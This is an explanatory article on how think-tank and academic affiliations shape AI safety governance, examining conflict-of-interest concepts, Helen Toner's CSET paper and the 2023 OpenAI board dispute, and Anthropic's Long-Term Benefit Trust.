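# Think-tank and academic affiliations in AI governance and their part in disputes over AI safety policy

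## Background: the institutions, the roles and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI governance covers the laws, company rules, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Think tanks, which may be independent or part of a university, produce research and advice meant to inform government policy. Many people who work on AI governance hold several posts at once. A professor may chair an AI company's safety committee, and the head of a think tank may help choose another company's directors. The same people testify before legislatures, sit on advisory panels and write reports on how governments should treat these companies. Some work for institutes whose donors include AI firms.

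Such affiliations drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner, also worked at a Georgetown University centre that studies AI policy. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days later and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

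### The companies, the institutes and the funder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. It still appoints all of the company's directors, and it held 26% of the company's shares after that year's restructuring. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release.

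Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company makes the Claude models and became publicly traded in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who own no shares in the company, elects a majority of its board.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown in 2019 with $55 million from a single funder, Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. He said in Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* that demand for AI policy analysis had far outgrown the supply.

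RAND, which Matheny later led, is a much older and broader institution. It started in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. By its own account, it receives money from governments, foundations and other donors, and runs four research centres for the federal government.

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so the couple rely on Open Philanthropy to direct most of their giving. Open Philanthropy has roots in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the ways of doing the most good and was an early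 source of money and staff for work on AI risk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists both AI safety and the effective altruism community among the causes Open Philanthropy has supported. In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving and described its mission as unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### Why AI companies recruit from think tanks and universities

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, can remove or sue them, and often pay them in shares. When Anthropic introduced its trust, it argued that this arrangement works badly where a company's decisions have large externalities, meaning costs or benefits for people who never agreed to the deal. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain over price and terms, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public through national security risks and economic upheaval as well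 as large benefits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public's interest against profit but does not make them answerable to the public. The company therefore wanted people with no financial interest in it to hold power over the board. All five of the first trustees led or had founded nonprofit organisations.

Academics and think-tank leaders appeal to AI companies partly because they are independent of investors and partly because they may have knowledge that investors lack. When OpenAI (2024) appointed Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, it cited his research on testing whether language models' safeguards hold. Anthropic said it chose Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for his national security experience.

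Companies also draw on appointees' reputations in their announcements. OpenAI (2021) introduced Toner as "a trusted voice" on the national security side of AI. Five years later the OpenAI Foundation called its new director Paul Christiano, a safety researcher with a post in the US government, "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs for following data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Because companies write these announcements for the public, they are decent evidence of what a company hoped to gain from an appointment but poor evidence of how the person behaved afterwards.

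A university post does not guarantee distance from industry either. Kolter already had roles at the engineering company Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, when he joined the board. Companies also recruit board members to meet other needs. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, with a possible stock market listing in view. Someone also has to choose the independent people, and at Anthropic the board chose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and that the founders' part in the selection could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

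### The camps in the dispute over safety policy

People who put catastrophic risk first worry that advanced AI could help someone kill on a large scale or could escape human control. They tend to favour safety tests before release, duties to report dangerous incidents, and some authority able to stop a model. Open Philanthropy is part of this group. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written shortly before Joe Biden took office, it said it focused on "transformative AI", meaning software with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. It acknowledged that few others in AI governance shared this focus, because the issues were speculative and beyond most people's planning horizon.

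A different group puts present harms first, including discrimination by automated decision systems, surveillance, fraud, unsafe chatbots and the use of creative work without consent. Its members usually want audits, liability and firmer enforcement of existing law. Many object that talk of future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting, and that it flatters AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful.

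Opponents of new regulation make two separate arguments. The first is that rules delay useful products and could hand the lead to China. The second is that a licence or a mandatory audit costs a start-up roughly as much as a large firm, which can absorb the expense far more easily. On this view, a safety law may drive out start-ups and can entrench the large companies it was meant to restrain.

The camps are not clearly divided. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unsure whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would lower catastrophic risk or raise it by favouring development in countries with weaker safety standards. It called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. A grant from a funder worried about catastrophe therefore does not show whether the recipient will support a particular bill.

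### Conflict, bias and misconduct

Much of the vocabulary for conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where people have studied them for longer than in AI policy. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, gives the standard account. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a person's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor, the nonprofit's mission for a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, or sound analysis for a policy researcher. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are respectable. The committee concentrated on money because it is easier to measure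 and regulate, but did not claim that it corrupts more than the others.

A conflict of interest is a situation, and it exists whether or not it affects the person's judgement. Bias is an actual distortion of that judgement, and it need not be deliberate. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) points to medical studies in which doctors sincerely denied an influence that researchers could measure. Misconduct is a breach of the rules, such as taking a kickback or suppressing a result. Saying that someone would never let a conflict affect her therefore does not show that she has none, and proof of a conflict does not establish wrongdoing.

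Conflicts also vary in severity, which the National Academies committee judged by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could follow. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's freedom to decide. Harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and how far the person must account for it. An overseer of a leading AI company scores high on several of these factors. The overseer has wide discretion, and the decisions may affect millions of people. Outsiders also see little of how such a company is governed, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well it is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

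Holding two posts often creates what the committee called a conflict of obligation, in which two duties each have a fair claim to come first and neither is a private interest. A researcher who sits on an organisation's board owes it loyalty, but she also owes her readers a candid account of it. Holding two posts can also create a conflict of commitment, where the problem is a lack of time.

An apparent conflict is a situation that a reasonable outsider would take for a conflict, whatever the person's real motives. The committee disliked the category because it thought every conflict is partly a matter of appearances, since outsiders can rarely see motives, and that a loose standard invites accusations from people who are ill-informed or already hostile. Yet the committee also named public confidence as one of the two purposes of conflict rules, and confidence depends on what outsiders can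 see. Much therefore depends on who counts as a reasonable outsider.

Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects to the medical framework on the grounds that "conflict of interest" had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy long before the Institute of Medicine offered its own. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* uses a wider definition that counts an ideological interest as a possible source of conflict. This matters for AI because critics of effective altruism often complain about a shared worldview more than about pay. Taken literally, though, the wider definition would cover nearly everyone with firm views on AI, including those critics.

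The usual remedies are disclosure (stating the interest), recusal (stepping aside from the decision) and divestment (giving the interest up). Christiano, for instance, kept his government post as a technical adviser when he joined the OpenAI Foundation, which said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all evaluations of models.

Two further terms describe whole systems. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Opponents of regulation use the phrase for safety rules that shut out small competitors, while advocates use it for weak rules that companies helped to write. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a post about Christiano's appointment, extended the idea to the field of AI safety itself, arguing that AI companies had "heavily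 captured" it. The revolving door is the movement of people between government, industry and the institutes that advise both. One example is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge and a Stanford law professor, who left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become an executive of the company.

### How an affiliation could matter

Access to officials is the most direct route to influence. Open Philanthropy was inspired by a 1991 example, in which the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for work on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers, including Ash Carter, to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterward to work with Senate aides on a draft of what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which funded hundreds of millions of dollars of work to dismantle and secure the arsenal. Nunn later spoke of the "astounding effect"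 of the researchers' report. But the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan, so even in this celebrated case it is unclear how much the briefing added.

An institution also gives its staff credibility. Helen Toner's staff page at CSET, the Georgetown centre she now directs, lists testimony to congressional committees and many press interviews. An audience that doesn't know her work may still trust Georgetown's name, and a company can gain the same trust by appointing someone like her to its board.

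Funders can help decide which questions researchers study without influencing the findings. RAND says its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests" and that its research is guided only by evidence. Both statements can be true. CSET, by contrast, says its agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's proposals.

An institute that depends on a funder may soften a criticism without being asked, because it needs its grant renewed. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the top bracket. The smaller donors include Google's charitable arm, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Musk Foundation, whose interests in AI policy barely overlap. The centre keeps a register of its employees' outside interests, reviews it regularly and can take people off projects. These rules address individuals' ties but cannot remove the centre's own need for money.

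A conflict of interest can also arise when someone owes duties to two bodies, as Toner did at CSET and OpenAI. Most directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the business that the foundation is supposed to control. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce this conflict, Kolter and Christiano sit only on the foundation's board and attend the company's meetings without a vote.

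The last route is shared outlook, which does not require money or a second post. People who trained in the same programmes, worked for the same funder and read the same authors may reach similar conclusions and find them obvious. This route is the hardest to distinguish from agreement on the merits.

### The rival explanation: selection

All of these routes assume that the affiliation changes something. Selection could also explain the pattern, because funders and companies pick people who already agree with them. If 30 of 100 policy researchers favour strict safety rules and a funder gives grants to 20 of those 30, then every grantee favours strict rules, compared with 10 of the other 80 researchers, or about 12%. Funding and opinion are strongly correlated in this example, even though no one has changed their mind.

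Judging by their own statements, funders and companies almost certainly choose some people partly for their existing interest in AI and its risks. Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted to "identify and empower" capable people with a passion for making transformative AI turn out well. Anthropic spent a year searching for trustees with, among other qualities, a deep understanding of AI's risks. But Open Philanthropy also said that it would support useful work by people with no interest in transformative AI, which suggests that it did not select only on this basis.

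Researchers whom a funder chose because they already agreed with it have not sold their opinions, but the money can still skew the debate without changing anyone's beliefs. In the imaginary case, the 20 grantees can now work full time, hire assistants and visit legislators while the other researchers teach classes. Officials may then hear the grantees' side of the argument far more often.

Readers can follow a documented dispute step by step and see how two duties conflict, but a single case cannot show how common such conflicts are. Appointment records show who held which posts at the same time, and funding records show who depended on whom, but neither shows what anyone would have written or decided without those posts or that funding. Employment records show how people moved between institutions and, if dated, help show whether a person's views came before or after the job.

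Audits of academics' ties measure how common the ties are and how often people disclose them. When Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019, between 15% and 20% of the purely academic ones acknowledged a company in some way, but only three papers in the whole set contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The method could not detect company posts that researchers left off their papers, or show whether any tie had changed a result. Interviews can cover discussions that leave no public record, but they rely on memory and candour. Comparing texts can show whether officials adopted an organisation's wording. Experiments deal best with selection bias, because the researcher randomly assigns who sees which affiliation or disclosure. They are well suited to testing whether an affiliation makes a claim more credible, but they cannot settle how years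 of funding affect the people who receive it.

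## A case in detail: the CSET paper and the OpenAI board in 2023

In October 2023 CSET published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. Helen Toner, who wrote it with two others, was also a director of OpenAI. Part of the paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected and discussed with a colleague whether Toner should leave the board. The board removed Altman a few weeks later.

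Many early accounts joined these events into one story, in which a think-tank paper set off the fight for control of OpenAI. The evidence has improved since then, largely because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman over the company's shift away from its nonprofit origins. Musk is a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Several people involved in the firing testified under oath in the suit, so sworn testimony now supports some claims that newspapers had attributed only to unnamed people.

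### How Toner came to hold both posts

Toner trained as a chemical engineer in Melbourne and took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. As a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then moved to Beijing to study Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. According to CSET, she was its director of strategy by June 2019, when she testified before a US government commission on economic and security relations with China.

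Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, which was CSET's main donor and had made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board after that grant and left in 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had recently left OpenAI to found a competitor, Anthropic, with her brother Dario and several colleagues. OpenAI said that its independent directors held no shares in the company, so critics of Toner's position worried more about her loyalty than about her financial interests.

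By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and nobody had replaced them.

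### What "Decoding Intentions" argued

Toner wrote the paper, *Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals*, with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Its subject comes from the study of war. Governments often have reasons to bluff, so other governments discount what they say. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science article, describes this credibility problem as central to many strategic questions. AI companies face a version of it, because a careless company can promise to be careful as easily as a careful one can.

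A costly signal is a way around this. The paper defined it as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to deliver. Suppose, for example, that a reputation for safety is worth 10 to any company. A promise to admit outside testers would cost a careful company 4, in staff time and delay, and a careless company 15, because the testers would find embarrassing faults. The careful company gains 6 by making the promise and the careless one loses 5, so only the careful company makes it, and outsiders can tell which company is careful. If the promise cost both companies 4, both would make it and outsiders could not tell them apart.

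Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it. CSET's summary of the paper gives examples of each.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
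| Installment costs | In the future, over the life of the commitment | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Most of the paper was about governments. One of its three case studies dealt with military AI and another with "democratic AI", the US government's effort to tie AI to human rights and privacy. Only the last dealt with companies. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a one-page set of lessons for policymakers, advises governments to practise signalling in exercises with allies and competitors, and mentions neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

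The trouble came from two examples in the company case study. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" describing the model's risks and the tests it had gone through. *Decoding Intentions* said that researchers had received the card well but that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The paper attributed this to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier as a low-key "research preview". ChatGPT ran on an older model that OpenAI's customers were already using, which was "presumably", according to the paper, why OpenAI had not published such detailed safety testing for it. But ChatGPT's success alarmed other technology companies. Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews, and *Decoding Intentions* said the result looked strikingly like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had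 said it wished to avoid. The paper also listed other people's complaints about OpenAI, over copyright, the working conditions of the people who label its data, and how easily users could get round its models' safeguards.

The paper contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a product of similar ability. It classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and said the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

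The paper's criticism of OpenAI was fairly mild. It described ChatGPT's effect on competitors as unintended, and it was meant to help officials interpret companies' behaviour, so it did not tell OpenAI to copy Anthropic. Its praise of Anthropic is easier to question. A delay is informative only if outsiders can tell that the company chose it on principle, and a company with an unfinished product or too few chips would also have waited. CSET's own one-page summary warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

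### From the paper to the vote

Altman told colleagues in an email quoted by The New York Times that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper and that it was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the data behind its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper to him as an academic analysis of how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies.

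The report that OpenAI's leaders then discussed removing Toner first came from one unnamed person involved in the conversations. Sutskever confirmed it under oath on October 1, 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he had discussed Toner's leaving with Altman and had, "at least at one point", supported it. What Altman told other people is less certain. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. Press accounts based on unnamed people were more specific, reporting that Altman had said McCauley wanted Toner gone and that McCauley had said no such thing.

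Sutskever was separately trying to remove Altman. He testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it impossible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures of 2023 produced that majority. After he talked with the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his account. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

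The four directors voted Altman out on Friday, November 17, 2023, and removed Brockman from the board. They said in a public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

Two episodes from the following weekend were later used against Toner, and Sutskever described both under oath. In one, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering with "something to the effect" that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and thought she had put it even more directly. He agreed that she could be right in extreme circumstances, but said that this was definitely not such a case. Her defenders read the remark more narrowly, to mean that an OpenAI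 entirely under Altman's control might serve the mission worse than no OpenAI at all.

The other episode was a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, which would take over the leadership. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more open to it, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not name.

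By Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and he said at the trial that he had changed his position to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). The two sides reached an agreement late the next day. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

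### Loyalty, academic freedom and the mission

Altman had a serious complaint, because company directors owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own and those of anyone else they work for. Criticism of OpenAI is more damaging from a director than from a professor, since it sounds like an admission and a regulator could quote it. As a board member, Toner could also have raised her concerns privately with the other directors. Altman's supporters argued that no board would tolerate a member who publicly criticised the organisation and praised its competitor.

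Sutskever broadly agreed. He told OpenAI's lawyer that it was a strange article for Toner to write and that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. His view deserves some weight because he reached it while he wanted Altman gone, but he could not recall what Toner had criticised, only that she had praised Anthropic.

One argument for Toner is that OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so its directors owed loyalty to that mission before the company's sales. Publishing the paper could therefore be part of her job if it was accurate and helped officials understand how AI companies behave. Open disagreement is also less unusual on nonprofit boards than Altman's supporters implied, and some charities welcome it. Another argument is academic freedom. If a researcher may not criticise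 a company whose board she sits on, readers have no reason to trust her praise of it, and she would do better not to write about it at all.

Whether Toner used confidential information also matters. The passage about ChatGPT drew on press reports and public events, and the word "presumably" suggests a guess from the outside at OpenAI's reasons. As a director, Toner could have found out what those reasons were. Leaving out anything she learned that way protected OpenAI's secrets, but readers could not tell whether "presumably" marked a guess or hinted at something she knew.

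None of the usual remedies would have satisfied everyone. The paper's author notes disclosed that Toner served, unpaid, on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Readers could take her position into account, but disclosure did not address Altman's objection that a director's name gave the criticism more force. If Toner had recused herself from the company case study, Imbrie and Daniels would have had to write it without one of CSET's best-informed authors. She could also have given up one of the two posts. But OpenAI had recruited her for expertise that she exercised at CSET, so a strict rule against holding both would have excluded the kind of director the company said it wanted.

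The paper is reasonably consistent with CSET's claim to take its agenda from policymakers and its own staff. It dealt mainly with international security, the centre's core subject, and two of its authors did not sit on OpenAI's board. Even so, a reasonable outsider would see one apparent conflict of interest, and probably two. Toner assessed OpenAI publicly while she owed it duties as a board member, and a leader of her former employer had close family ties to the company that came out better in the comparison. There is no evidence that either tie affected what the paper said. The comparison rested on public facts, and someone with no ties to either company could have made it.

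### Competing explanations of the firing

Toner has denied that the board fired Altman in retaliation or self-defence over the paper, although it can look that way because he tried to remove her in October and the board fired him in November. In the 2024 podcast she said that the press had overplayed the paper, and that the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when the dispute over it began. She has an interest in saying so, but Sutskever's vote supports her account. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, so a majority needed all four of the other directors, including Sutskever. He disliked the paper and had at one point wanted Toner off the board because of it, but he still voted to fire Altman. By his own account, he had been thinking about doing so since at least the previous autumn, a year before the paper came out.

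The paper could still have affected the timing. Without Toner, Altman's opponents would have had three votes to two, and a new director friendly to him could have erased their majority. The attempt to remove her may also have given the other directors another reason to distrust Altman if, as she and the press accounts allege, he misrepresented McCauley's views. In that case the paper mattered mainly because of how Altman responded to it, and it is part of the argument over his honesty.

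The record much more strongly supports Altman's lack of candour as the main reason for the firing. Toner told the court that there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune reported. She also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she was used to directors not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. A former director who had voted for the firing testified that Altman's lies had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to Atkins (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. These witnesses were defending their own decision, but the board gave the same explanation on the day of the firing, before anyone knew the outcome.

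Murati's testimony is useful because she did not vote. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no.

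Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same incident. His source was Murati, and he never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Sutskever relied on Murati again for the claim that Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, because of similar behaviour. She had told him about a conversation with another executive, whom he did not ask either. The memo named people the directors might want to talk to, but he knew of no discussion about following this up. At the deposition he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's sworn account in 2026 therefore strengthened an accusation that the board had acted on in 2023 without much verification.

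Sutskever's evidence also has weaknesses. Part of the memo concerned Altman's handling of Jakub Pachocki, a research leader whom Altman had allegedly set against Sutskever, so Sutskever had a personal grievance as well as a concern about management. When he was deposed, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both might have encouraged him to play down his complaints about Altman, which makes it more notable that he stood by most of them. He also could not remember many details.

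The remaining explanation is that effective altruism led to Altman's removal. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had sat on the board of a British charity that housed effective altruism projects. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him about the links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, from there to Karnofsky, and from Karnofsky to the Amodeis and Anthropic. Her questions implied that Toner's network wanted OpenAI weakened or controlled by Anthropic. But Eddy supplied most of the links herself. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy and was unsure whether Karnofsky was still associated with Anthropic.

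The merger proposal is the best evidence for this theory, since it would have put OpenAI under people in Toner's wider circle. But it came after the firing, when the directors faced a revolt and urgently needed new leadership, which would also explain it. The votes are also evidence against the theory, because the firing could not have passed without Sutskever and D'Angelo, and neither was a prominent effective altruist. Sutskever strongly opposed the merger, so that was not why he voted for the firing. A shared outlook may well have made Toner and McCauley quicker to see dishonesty as a safety problem, or more willing to risk the company's future, but no testimony shows that it did.

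An outside review also bears on all three explanations. As part of the settlement, a committee of two new board members, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, after the lawyers had held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the firing followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved too quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

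These findings fit the candour explanation better than the others, and they count against the idea that the directors fired Altman because they feared a dangerous new model. But concerns about trust and safety overlapped, because a false statement about a safety review raises both. OpenAI released only the summary, and Taylor and Summers had joined under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Toner and McCauley replied publicly that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable in a company building such a technology.

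In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Jurors were considering OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins and did not have to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman.

### After the board

Toner stayed at CSET, and the dispute made her far better known. In May 2024 she and McCauley drew on their experience at OpenAI to argue in The Economist that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves, and they called for government regulation. A year later she gave a House subcommittee recommendations for making American AI companies more secure and transparent. OpenAI had drawn on her authority as a think-tank researcher in 2021, and her time there now added to that authority.

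Toner became CSET's interim executive director on September 2, 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick. In CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, Joel Hellman, the dean of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, credited her with helping to build the centre "from the ground up". In an interview that CSET excerpted as *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People’s Voice*, she described the job as leading a team of about 50, including researchers and data specialists. She was still interim director when her testimony about Altman was played to jurors, and became permanent director in June 2026. Georgetown evidently did not think the dispute disqualified her. But CSET's director has testified about the honesty of the chief executive of a company that CSET studies, and readers of its work on OpenAI may reasonably want to know that.

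Toner's job at CSET may also have made her a more independent director, because she didn't rely on her OpenAI seat for her living. Sutskever, who had shares and a research team at OpenAI, changed sides within days. This contrast is at most weak evidence, because Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his shares that weekend, and D'Angelo, who had his own company to run, helped negotiate Altman's return.

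Distance from OpenAI also had disadvantages. Sutskever rarely dealt with Toner and McCauley in 2023, and he blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. But Sutskever, who worked at the company every day, also misjudged its employees. He had not expected them to feel strongly about the firing either way.

The dispute shows that a director can have a serious conflict without a financial stake, since Toner's seat was unpaid and she had disclosed it. It is a poor guide to ordinary conflicts, though, because it is famous for having gone so badly. When a director quietly drops a critical paragraph from a paper, there is no email for a newspaper to quote and no deposition. We also can't know what would have happened in 2023 with someone else in Toner's seat. Sutskever's year of doubts suggests that Altman might have faced a vote even if she had never worked at a think tank.

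## Appointment records: who has overseen OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

After OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, both OpenAI and Anthropic kept recruiting overseers from universities, think tanks and charities. Company announcements, securities filings and press reports give these people's names, other posts and departure dates. Because the records cover appointments that drew little attention as well as notorious ones, they are a useful check against generalising from Toner's unusual case.

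### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which lawyers later reworked into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold and which lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The stock pays nothing, so the trust does not profit when the company's value rises. The share of the board elected by the trustees would grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority within four years.

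Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust could fill four of them by early October 2026. Holders of common stock filled two with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock filled one.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's share-offering papers deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a new model too dangerous to release, they could advise the board to hold it back. If the directors they had chosen refused, the trustees could replace them, but they could not order the delay themselves.

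Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major steps. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions. But Anthropic's own 2023 description supports only a right to notice, which would give the trustees time to act through their directors.

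Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for one-year terms, in consultation with the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust, compares this to how a hospital's directors choose new colleagues. It describes the aim as "a degree of independence" together with "a close working relationship" between trust and company. These aims can conflict, because a trustee who annoyed the management would need colleagues' votes again within a year, and the management has some say, though how much is unclear, in who those colleagues are.

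When Anthropic announced the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment, it said that the trustees hold no shares, take no part of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. That removes the most obvious secondary interest, because a trustee does not get richer if Anthropic rushes out a product. Other secondary interests remain, including those of the trustee's main employer and the hope of a later job.

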